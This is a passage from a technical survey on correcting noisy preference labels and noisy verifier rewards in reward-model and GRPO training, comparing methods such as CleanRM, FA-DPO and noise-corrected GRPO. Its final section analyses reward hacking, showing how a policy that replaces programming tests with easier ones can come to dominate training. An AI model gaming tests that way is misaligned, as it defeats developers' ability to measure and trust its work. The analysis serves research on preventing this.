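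They also average 80% with μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.2, so the average alone does not determine the rates. Pan and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the true rates, but the proof assumes that the matching can separate truly good answers from truly bad ones with similar meanings. It also treats the estimated label as an average over many recordings of an answer, but in training each answer has only one recording, and its estimated label is always at least 1 or at most 0. The proof therefore does not show that the procedure finds the right rates in practice, and the experiments do not compare the estimated rates with the simulated ones.

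For those experiments, the team converted the ratings in three datasets into good or bad labels and treated these as true. They set aside 5% as the trusted set and flipped some of the other labels, with a probability that depended on the answer. The table shows R², the share of the variance in the unflipped test labels that the model explains. A negative value means that the model did worse than always predicting the average.

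| Method | Trusted labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Forward correction | No | −0.100 | 0.403 | 0.684 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | Yes | 0.062 | 0.423 | 0.716 |
| Gold Loss Correction | Yes | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| VRI | Yes | 0.271 | 0.466 | 0.754 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
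| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The older trusted-set methods carry over in that they beat training without correction on all three datasets. But on HelpSteer, Gold Loss Correction and Meta-Weight-Net explain less than a tenth of the variance. Gold Loss Correction applies the same two flip rates to every answer, and Meta-Weight-Net gives equal weight to examples with equal loss. When Pan and colleagues replaced CleanRM's individual flip rates with one rate for all answers, its R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100.

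SelectiveRM did better than most of the trusted-set methods without using any trusted labels. It also relies on optimal transport, but it matches recorded labels to the reward model's own predictions for similar answers. It leaves a fixed share of the labels, those that fit worst, unmatched, and the reward model does not learn from them. In the SelectiveRM paper, Pan and colleagues found that the best share to leave out is close to the noise rate. A developer therefore still needs a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong, which could come from a trusted set.

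The same paper reports an R² of 0.308 for SelectiveRM on HelpSteer and 0.087 without correction. The uncorrected figure is far from the −0.187 in the *CleanRM* experiments, which use the same dataset and starting model but simulate the errors differently. How much a correction appears to help therefore depends heavily on which errors the researchers simulate.

### What CleanRM's results leave open

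Neither the main results nor the appendix includes a model trained on the trusted labels alone. This matters because 5% is still very roughly 1,500 labels on HelpSteer and several thousand on each of the other datasets. The main tests also start from an existing reward model, which has already learned from other preference data to tell good answers from bad ones, so a few thousand clean labels might be enough to adapt it. On the shop photographs in Clothing1M, direct training on the trusted images contributed far more than loss correction did, and the same could be true here.

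CleanRM again did best in tests on PKU-SafeRLHF with Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. With the smallest Qwen3 model, R² was 0.611 without correction, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.764 with CleanRM. CleanRM's advantage therefore does not depend on one starting model, though TrainRef also achieved most of the improvement.

The simulated errors may also be unusually easy to learn. Pan and colleagues trained a reward model on the clean labels and used its predictions to set each answer's flip probability. CleanRM's error-rate network contains the same kind of language model, so it is well suited to learning the pattern of these errors. Real errors caused by tired annotators or ambiguous prompts may not follow a pattern that can be learned from the text.

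Measures other than R² are also reasonable, and CleanRM does not lead on all of them. It had the lowest squared error on every dataset, but not the lowest absolute error. On HelpSteer, its average absolute error was 0.163, while one method without trusted labels reached 0.076. The reported results also do not include how often each reward model scores a good answer above a bad one, which matters more for training a policy than the exact scores do. Applying the method to comparisons remains future work. In principle, the pairwise loss could use a separate ρ for each pair, but the matching would then have to measure how similar two pairs are.

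The team also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two policies with GRPO. They then gave the policies harmful requests from three benchmarks, and a language model judged whether each response was safe. The table shows the percentage of safe responses.

| Policy | Benchmark | No correction | SelectiveRM | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench | 66.5 | 72.7 | 74.9 | 79.4 |
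| Qwen3-8B | FFT | 28.7 | 43.2 | 44.3 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | DAN | 59.5 | 66.1 | 67.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 52.2 | 64.8 | 66.7 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | FFT | 39.9 | 54.4 | 55.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DAN | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.0 | 57.5 |

The methods rank in the same order in all six rows, and that order matches their R² ranking on this dataset, which is good evidence that better reward models led to safer policies. The size of the effect is less certain, because SelectiveRM's gains over no correction are 6 to 15 percentage points here but were 1 to 5 points in its own paper, which used different policies and simulated errors.

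The judge counted every refusal as safe, so a policy that refused everything would have scored 100%, and the experiment did not test whether the policies still answered harmless questions. Pan and colleagues also trained for only 20 steps, which they chose as enough to improve the policy without over-optimising the reward. The results therefore do not show how well the corrected rewards would work in longer training.

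### Inferring flips without a trusted set

Other methods try to infer each pair's flip probability from the noisy comparisons themselves. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose one called FA-DPO. A logistic regression predicts the flip probability ε of a pair from the lengths of the answers, how probable the policy finds them and how far apart their scores are. FA-DPO then applies forward correction, with the loss

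−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

where p is now the policy's predicted probability that the recorded winner is better. Training alternates between the regression and the policy. A pair with ε = 0.5 has no effect on the policy, and above 0.5 the pair pushes the policy towards the recorded loser.

This loss stays the same if ε becomes 1 − ε and p becomes 1 − p. A model that prefers all the right answers and one that prefers all the wrong answers can therefore fit the data equally well if they make opposite assumptions about the annotators. This is a small version of the mirrored worlds in the proof by Everitt and colleagues. FA-DPO avoids the ambiguity by training the policy briefly before estimating any flips, which works if most labels are right and the policy learns the common pattern first. RE-PO, which estimates a reliability for each annotator, has the same ambiguity, and Cao and colleagues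 start every annotator at a reliability of at least 50%. A few trusted pairs would distinguish the two models without either assumption.

To test FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in two datasets. The table shows how often a one-billion-parameter model scored the better answer higher on UltraFeedback test pairs with unflipped labels.

| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
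|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| DPO with one known or tuned flip rate | 70.1 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |

The middle row shows the loss of Chowdhury and colleagues. At 40% it does worse than guessing, probably because the flips were not random. A separate model assigned each pair a flip probability, and the researchers flipped the pairs with a probability above 0.8. Nearly all the labels for pairs of that kind are wrong, so a correction based on the average flip rate leaves the preference reversed and widens the margin.

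FA-DPO recovered almost completely from the same flips, but the test favored it because the flips were generated by a logistic regression on similar features to those in FA-DPO's own logistic regression. FA-DPO's predicted flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.935 with the actual ones. With no added flips, only the errors already in UltraFeedback remained. FA-DPO then predicted the test labels better than plain DPO, but its policy's win rate over its starting point was no higher, at 66.9% against 67.0%.

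Some doubtful pairs have no right label to recover because the two answers are equally good. *PLC-DPO* (2026) therefore uses the policy's own margins to classify each pair as clean, flipped or tied, but this makes the result depend on the model being trained. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* also uses no trusted examples, but it changes the training objective to tolerate noise.

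*Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a small trusted set to avoid the ambiguity. Its method, PerpCorrect, relies on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. PerpCorrect first trains a stand-in model on trusted comparisons, so that good answers have lower perplexity than bad ones. If the recorded winner of an untrusted pair has much higher perplexity than the loser, PerpCorrect swaps the label. It adds the clearest cases to the stand-in model's training data, then uses the improved model to correct the rest. The policy can then train on the corrected data with any ordinary loss.

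The experiments flipped 10 to 40% of the labels in Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's data in which the better answers are easy to recognise. In the FA-DPO experiments, plain DPO with a one-billion-parameter model reached 98.9% accuracy on this dataset when no labels were flipped. When two answers are similar in quality, a label that surprises the model is much weaker evidence of a flip.

### Cleaning real preference data

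All of these tests add artificial errors to data that the researchers treat as correct. PrefCleanBench, the benchmark in *Clean First, Align Later*, instead uses four public datasets with their existing errors. Yeh and Li cleaned each dataset in 13 ways and trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned version with DPO. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' answers. None of the 13 methods uses a trusted set, so the results are a baseline for methods that do.

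| Cleaning method | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Delete if GPT-4o disagrees with the label | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Delete pairs with the lowest reward margins | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Delete if all six public reward models disagree | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Delete if most of the six disagree | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
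| Keep only the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Deleting the pairs on which most of the six reward models disagreed with the label gave the highest score on every dataset. The method also transferred well across eight training algorithms and the four datasets, raising the score in 30 of 32 cases. A group of independent reward models is therefore a strong baseline that needs no new human labels.

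But a method can raise the score without finding labelling errors. Selecting complex prompts, which ignores the labels, did better than GPT-4o's judgments on three of the four datasets. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the majority vote flagged in HelpSteer2, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Deleting such pairs helps even when their labels are right, but swapping their labels does not.

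In the PKU-SafeRLHF column, deleting the pairs on which all six models disagree with the label nearly halved the score. Deleting all the pairs on which most of the models disagree with it raised the score by a third, even though this larger group includes the smaller one. Label quality alone can hardly explain this, so training on that dataset may be unstable, and differences of a few points there deserve caution.

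Deleting too much data also does harm. The margin-based method trains eight reward models on the data and deletes the pairs with the lowest average margins. On UltraFeedback, where Cleanlab flagged only 6% of the ratings, deleting 10% of the pairs lowered the score from 4.11 to 3.99, and deleting 40% lowered it to 3.73. A trusted set could help a developer choose how much to delete. Yeh and Li note that, without verified labels, they cannot measure how many errors a method misses or how many correct labels it flags, and they suggest building a benchmark with some verified labels.

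The gradient methods of the previous section could also use a trusted set to identify harmful pairs. For comparisons, the gradient depends on the difference between the two answers, so anything they share cancels out. Suppose again that a model scores answers by relevance and length, with both parameters at zero. If an annotator chose an answer that is less relevant by 1 and longer by 2 than the other, the difference is (−1, 2), and the pair's gradient is −0.5 times that, or (0.5, −1).

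If the better answer in a trusted pair is more relevant by 1 and longer by 1, the dot product of the two gradients is 0.25 × (−1 + 2) = 0.25, and the biased choice looks useful. If the better trusted answer is shorter by 1, the dot product is 0.25 × (−1 − 2) = −0.75, and the choice looks harmful. An influence function would rescale these numbers by the curvature of the loss, but it would rely on the same contrast. To detect a bias towards length, the trusted set must include pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

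### Verified labels as a guide for model annotators

The largest project of this kind, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), uses verified labels to guide other annotators rather than to estimate error rates. It collected 40 million public preference pairs and trained a family of reward models on 26 million of them. People verified only a small part of the data, and language models did the rest.

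The first stage built up about a million pairs over eight rounds. In each round, people checked some pairs to produce "gold" labels, and language models labelled others to produce "silver" ones. The team trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold pairs. To focus on the reward model's weak spots, they looked for up to eight similar unverified pairs for each gold pair it got wrong. For each one it got right, they looked for fewer as its confidence rose, with four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt to show how people had judged such cases, and the team combined their votes.

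The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs with two filters and no new human labels. One filter kept a pair if the best reward model so far agreed with its label, and otherwise sent the pair to the language models. The other used a separate reward model trained only on gold pairs, and kept a label if both this model and either the language models or the best reward model agreed with it. The separate model is a useful check because the best reward model learned from silver labels and may share the language models' mistakes.

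The resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for a strong earlier open model with 70 billion. This improvement depended on more than the amount of data. In an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the previous best open model.

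Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the verified labels only on the first round, because repeating the whole process would have taken too long. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Showing those models similar verified pairs added 0.9 points. Having people filter the pairs gave the largest gain, 2.3 points over the initial model. Verified labels therefore improved the models' labels, but pair for pair they were more useful as training data. The full pipeline uses verified pairs to guide the models because people could not have checked 26 million pairs.

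The project also had more success with swapped labels than PrefCleanBench did. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 85.8% to 88.6%. Swapping helps only when a label is very likely to be wrong. The project's judges had gold examples to follow, and in these pairs they had preferred the response recorded as the loser. The public reward models in PrefCleanBench had no verified examples from the dataset they were judging.

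The benefit of human checking depended mostly on how annotators checked the pairs. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the initial model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. With a description of the task and guidelines for judging that particular pair, they raised it to 72.1. The full protocol, which required them to search the web for factual claims and run the code for programming answers, raised it to 74.2. Under that protocol, annotators could also consult language models but had to make the decision themselves.

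## Correcting rewards during reinforcement learning

A reward model learns from a fixed set of labels, which a developer can correct before policy training begins. In RLVR, most of the feedback is produced during training, as the verifier scores the policy's new answers at every step, so nobody can check each score by hand. The developer can still measure how often the verifier is wrong on a trusted sample, then use that error rate to adjust every reward as it arrives.

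### The corrected reward

Let r̃ be the reward the verifier gives, 1 or 0, and r* the reward a perfect verifier would give. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a right one with probability ρ⁻. A wrong answer therefore earns ρ⁺ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ⁻, or in one line:

average r̃ = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*

Solving for r* gives the corrected reward:

r̂ = (r̃ − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

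This applies backward correction to a reward, and it has the same form as the soft labels in *CleanRM*. With ρ⁺ = 0.3 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, an accepted answer receives a reward of 1.17 and a rejected one receives −0.5.

The denominator, 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, is the average reward for right answers minus the average reward for wrong ones. Researchers call it Youden's index, or J. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, an uninformative one has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative J. In the example, J is 0.6.

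### Why GRPO cancels the correction

Researchers call the weight that GRPO gives each answer its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Comparing answers within a group saves training a second network to predict how much reward each prompt should earn. It also undoes the correction. Suppose the verifier accepts one answer in a group of four:

| Step | Raw reward: accepted | Raw reward: each rejected | Corrected reward: accepted | Corrected reward: each rejected |
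|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 1.17 | −0.50 |
| Subtract the group mean | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.25 | −0.42 |
| Divide by the standard deviation | 1.73 | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

The corrected reward is the raw reward multiplied by 1/J and shifted by a constant. Subtracting the mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier except for its sign. The correction can therefore change the result only if J is negative, in which case it reverses the sign of every weight.

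A variant called Dr. GRPO ("done right") skips the division, so the correction makes every weight 1/J times as large, or 1.67 times in the example. This makes the reward count for more against the Kullback–Leibler penalty, but it still doesn't change which answers to a prompt the policy learns to prefer. If one pair of error rates applies to every prompt, a developer could get the same best policy by leaving the rewards uncorrected and multiplying the penalty's strength, β, by J.

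### Corrections that survive normalisation

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) use the corrected reward in this way with Dr. GRPO. For ordinary GRPO, they also replace the divisor. They show that noise multiplies GRPO's average update on a prompt by Jσ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation of the correct rewards and σ̃ is that of the noisy ones. With the example's error rates, this factor is 0.61 if the policy answers the prompt correctly half the time and 0.28 if it does so 5% of the time, so noise shrinks the updates on hard prompts the most. Dividing the corrected rewards by σ instead of σ̃ would restore the balance between prompts.

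El Mansouri and colleagues estimate σ, which can't be observed directly, by taking the variance of the corrected rewards in the group and subtracting the part that the verifier's errors add. This estimate is unreliable in small groups. In the group of four, it raises the single accepted answer's weight from 1.73 to 4.33, but if two answers were accepted, the weight of each would rise only from 1 to 1.24. A verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers will often accept exactly one of four wrong answers, so the largest increase may go to a group with no right answer.

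To measure the error rates, the team set aside 20% of the training questions, which is about 1,494 of the 7,473 in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They kept the correct answers to half of these and spoiled the others by changing numbers or, for programming tasks, adding bugs. They then counted how often the reward model misjudged each type of answer. These trusted labels take little work to produce because the researchers know which answers they spoiled. But the reward model may reject an answer with a changed number more easily than a mistake the policy makes itself, in which case the estimate of ρ⁺ is too low.

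The table shows percentage accuracy with the estimated rates, using GSM8K for mathematics and a dataset called APPS for programming.

| Algorithm | Policy | Reward model | J | No correction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, maths | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| Dr. GRPO, maths | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | 0.59 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Dr. GRPO, maths | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 64.0 | 68.5 |
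| Dr. GRPO, maths | Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B | 0.59 | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| GRPO, maths | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 76.5 | 79.1 |
| GRPO, maths | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | 0.59 | 72.4 | 75.2 |
| Dr. GRPO, code | Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| Dr. GRPO, code | Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 8.6 | 8.7 |

Accuracy rose in every row of the table, but another result from the same experiments casts doubt on the size of the gains. El Mansouri and colleagues also ran GRPO with the corrected reward and the ordinary divisor, a combination in which the correction cancels out. With the Llama reward model, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%, which they take as evidence that the correction does harm without the new divisor. By their own algebra, though, the two runs make the same updates, so the 3.7-point gap must have another cause, such as chance differences between runs.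 The gap is larger than either GRPO gain in the table. Gupta and Joshi list the paper among those whose central results rest on a single random seed or a single pair of policy and judge.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived a similar backward correction and a forward one that requires only ρ⁻. The forward correction reweights the answers so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with correct rewards. Weights of ρ⁻ for an accepted answer and −(1 − ρ⁻) for a rejected one have this property. With the example's rates, these are 0.1 and −0.9:

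Right answer: 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Wrong answer: 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.6

On average, the update pushes wrong answers down by J and does not push right ones in either direction, so probability shifts to the right ones. The method does not divide by J, so the weights stay small even when the verifier is poor. These weights must also be applied after normalisation, because subtracting the group mean would turn them back into the raw values of 0.75 and −0.25.

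To estimate ρ⁻ during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the rule-based checker's rejections, about 10% of them according to Gupta and Joshi. Suppose the checker accepts 540 of 1,000 answers, all of them right, and the small model finds that 6 of 46 sampled rejections were also right. That implies 60 wrongly rejected answers among the 460 rejections, so ρ⁻ is 60 out of 600 right answers, or 10%. This estimate depends on the accuracy of the recheck. With the language-model verifier described earlier, which accepted a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, the estimate would be about 25%. Testing the rechecking model on a small trusted set could reveal this problem.

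When the checker's rejections depended on formatting, forward correction reached a score of 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, it scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a rule-based reward. *TinyV* (2025) instead uses the recheck to change the rewards directly. A verifier with 1.5 billion parameters examines every answer that the rule-based checker rejects and restores the reward if the answer is right. Gupta and Joshi report that this added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. If a recheck adds so little time, using it to estimate an average error rate seems roundabout.

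### When noise only slows learning

If random errors leave the direction of the average update unchanged, training should still arrive at the right answers, only later. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, developed this argument for GRPO. Let w be the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that are wrong. Right answers have a higher average advantage than wrong ones by J/σ̃, and w changes at the rate

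−η (J/σ̃) w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate. Every other term is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero the policy drifts, and below zero wrong answers take over. In the title's terms, noise affects the rate of learning but not its fate. Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with J = 0.5 requires about twice as many training steps as a perfect one.

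That figure holds when the policy is right about half the time. Late in training, the penalty is larger if the verifier ever rejects right answers, because the share of wrong answers then falls as 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is training time. Cutting the remaining errors tenfold then takes ten times as long, compared with about three times if the verifier never rejects right answers. The argument also applies only if the policy produces some right answers, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

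Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a three-billion-parameter model on Python programming tasks. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. But training had a fixed length, so slower learning left the final model less accurate. At J = 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without noise.

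Other studies disagree about which kind of error is worse. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), 10% false negatives lowered GRPO's average score from 48.4 to 47.8, and 10% false positives lowered it to 46.8. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found false negatives more harmful on GSM8K. The formula may explain the disagreement, because with J fixed at 0.3, σ̃ is larger and learning is slower when the more frequent error affects the more common kind of answer. Hard programming tasks produce mostly wrong answers, which false positives affect, while small models already give many correct answers on GSM8K, which false negatives affect.

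*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie et al., 2025) shows that some models can tolerate many wrong rewards. With rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. It learned nothing when half the rewards were flipped, where J is zero. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4.

The harm from flipped rewards also depends on how the flips are distributed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained policies on programming tasks with groups of eight answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping 10% of individual answers' rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that a group in which all the rewards are equal doesn't affect GRPO's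 update. If all eight answers are right, flipping the whole group leaves the rewards equal, so the group still has no effect. Flipping only one reward gives that answer a weight of −2.65, so GRPO makes it less likely even though it is right.

Some of the apparent tolerance to noisy rewards may have little to do with the rewards themselves. Lv and colleagues found that rewarding typical reasoning phrases, without checking any answers, also improved accuracy. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but did little for Llama models. Random rewards have a J of zero, so the model cannot have learned from them which answers were right. It may have seen the test before, since it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text. Of the 46 studies in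 the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

More computing power doesn't always make up for noise either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this by sampling more answers per prompt, and the gap in accuracy persisted. This tests the theory only partially, because the theory concerns more training steps. The Kullback–Leibler penalty can also keep the policy from ever catching up. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with this penalty, noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles, by an amount that depends on the penalty's weight, β. If the starting model is right 20% of the time and β = 1, their formula gives 68% with a perfect verifier and 46% with the example's error rates. With β = 0.1, both exceed 99.9%, so with a weak penalty the limited length of training probably matters more.

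### Wrong answer keys

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) challenges the view that RLVR tolerates bad data. In earlier work, a policy improved a great deal even when researchers trained it on an answer key made entirely of a model's supposedly wrong answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

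They then used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists, and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data. That figure is only an estimate of the share of mislabelled answers, because GPT-5 Pro can make mistakes, but removing too many answers does no harm when the aim is a key that contains only wrong ones.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 wrong answers gave accuracy 8.5 to 10.0 points lower than training on correct ones, depending on the benchmark. This was no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. Smaller amounts of noise did less damage, with an average loss of 1.5 points when 10% of the answer key was wrong. "Destructive" is therefore a strong word for the effect of noise at the levels found in a reasonably careful dataset.

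Zhu and Kang also trained with half the answers in the key wrong and tried five modified algorithms, including the forward correction of Cai and colleagues with the true noise rate. None consistently beat plain GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with a clean key.

These results don't contradict those of Lv and colleagues, because they involve different kinds of error. Suppose a problem's answer is 12 but the key says 14, and the policy answers 14 ten times in sixteen and 12 four times. The verifier accepts every 14 and rejects every 12. GRPO gives each 14 a weight of +0.77 and each 12 a weight of −1.29. The key is wrong every time the problem comes up, so extra samples only reinforce the mistake. If each verdict instead had an independent 40% chance of being flipped, the verifier would accept 60% of the 12s and 40% of the 14s, so over many samples training would favor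 the right answer.

Correcting with the average error rate does not fix the rewards here. The verifier rejects every right answer to this problem and accepts most of the wrong ones, so J is negative for this problem. The correction uses J averaged over all problems, which is positive, so it still gives accepted answers a higher reward than rejected ones. To reverse that order, the developer would have to know that this problem's key is wrong, and then it would be simpler to correct the key.

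Lv and colleagues also flipped rewards for whole questions, but chose the questions at random. The policy uses the same parameters for all questions, so what it learned from the 60% with correct rewards could outweigh what it learned from the other 40%. Zhu and Kang took their wrong answer keys from the errors of the model they trained. That model earned on average 149% more reward from the wrong key than from the correct one, because it already tended to give those wrong answers.

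Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish active from inactive wrong labels. A label is active if the policy sometimes produces the wrong answer it specifies, and so can be rewarded for it. With an inactive label, every answer earns zero, so the training example is mostly wasted. Their method revises labels during training and gained 3.6 to 3.9 points. Inactive labels may sometimes do harm, though. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as the answer key, which the policy would rarely match, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model.

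Not every repeated error does harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied programming tests that accept the same wrong programs every time. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The policy did not come to rely on the flawed tests over 800 steps.

Real verifiers' errors seem to fall between random flips and fixed wrong answer keys. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight answers, and Gupta and Joshi give the correlation between errors in the same group as 0.53. At that correlation, eight verdicts give about as much information on the verifier's average error as 1.7 independent ones would. Some of the correlation may be due to hard problems. The survey also cites a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a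 policy worse than before training. If a judge with 81% accuracy erred equally often on right and wrong answers, J would be about 0.6 and the policy should have improved, so these judges' errors were probably not random.

### Relabelling Text2SQL

Zhu and Kang also tested errors made by people. They drew 600 random training items from BIRD, a widely used dataset for Text2SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. One author proposed a correction to each faulty item, a second checked it, and a third settled disagreements. They found and corrected errors in 372 items, or 62%.

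They then trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on either the original or the corrected items, and tested them on questions whose answers others had already corrected. Models trained on the original items were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. Forward correction did not consistently improve accuracy. Models that used it on the original items were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones, and one model did clearly worse with it than with plain GRPO.

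Relabelling therefore helped where reweighting the gradient did not. But Zhu and Kang checked all 600 items, so their experiment supports checking the training data carefully, not relying on a few checked items to correct the rest. It also suggests that in RLVR a modest number of verified problems can be more useful as training data than as a sample for estimating error rates, because the policy can train on each problem many times. Zhu and Kang went through their 600 items ten times.

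### Which corrections researchers have tested on which errors

Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error. The table combines their findings with the results above.

| Remedy | Errors in the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the gradient with estimated error rates | Random flips, formatting errors, real reward models | Mostly gains, from 0.1 to 6.7 points with real verifiers or reward models |
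| Correcting the gradient with the true noise rate | Wrong keys based on the model's own mistakes | No consistent gain |
| Regularisation designed for noise | Random label corruption | Depends on the model |
| Stronger or additional verifier | Right answers that rules reject | Gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points |
| Relabelling every item | Human errors in Text2SQL | Gains of 5.7 to 12.1 points |
| Repairing the 18 worst test suites | Programming tests that accept wrong code | About half of the wrongly accepted code eliminated |

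*Audit-First VAPO* (2026) tests a wider range of errors in one experiment, comparing a correction based on estimated error rates with a method that updates the policy only on verdicts that pass a statistical reliability check. The five noise conditions include mostly false positives, mostly false negatives, and two verifiers that make the same mistakes. The selective method was 1.6 to 2.0 points more accurate in all five, although it used only 37 to 42% of the possible updates, compared with 80 to 87% for the correction. The correction's accuracy was lowest (71.3%) when the two verifiers shared their mistakes and highest (72.4%) when false positives and false negatives were equally common.

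None of these five conditions includes a trick that the policy can use to reliably earn a false reward. Egashira and colleagues showed that such tricks can stall training or make accuracy collapse. Gupta and Joshi found no tests of whether the corrections by Cai and colleagues or El Mansouri and colleagues work against them.

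## Errors that the policy learns to exploit

A correction based on a trusted set works only if the verifier keeps making errors at the rate measured on that set. Purely random errors meet this condition because the policy cannot influence them. But if the verifier always rewards a certain kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind of answer more common, and the error rate rises.

### How a rare error takes over

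Suppose a verifier for programming problems makes only one kind of mistake, which is to accept any program that uses a certain trick, such as replacing the tests with easier ones. On a set of hard problems, 0.1% of the starting policy's programs use the trick, 0.02% solve the problem, and the rest fail. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty of strength β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds that a program is accepted by e^(1/0.1), or about 22,000.

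| Program | Reward | Share at the start | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 1 | 0.02% | 16% |
| Uses the trick | 1 | 0.10% | 80% |
| Simply fails | 0 | 99.88% | 4% |

The false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 96%. A developer who draws a trusted set of 500 programs at the start has a 61% chance of seeing no examples of the trick. Even knowing the exact starting rate would not help, because the corrected reward is 1 for an accepted program and −0.001 for a rejected one. The correction treats all accepted programs alike, so it cannot distinguish the trick from a real solution.

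The trick wins here because real solutions are rare. If the starting policy solved 20% of the problems, the same calculation would give the trick a final share of only 0.5%. But the same policy handles both hard and easy problems, so a behavior it learns on the hard ones may spread to the easy ones.

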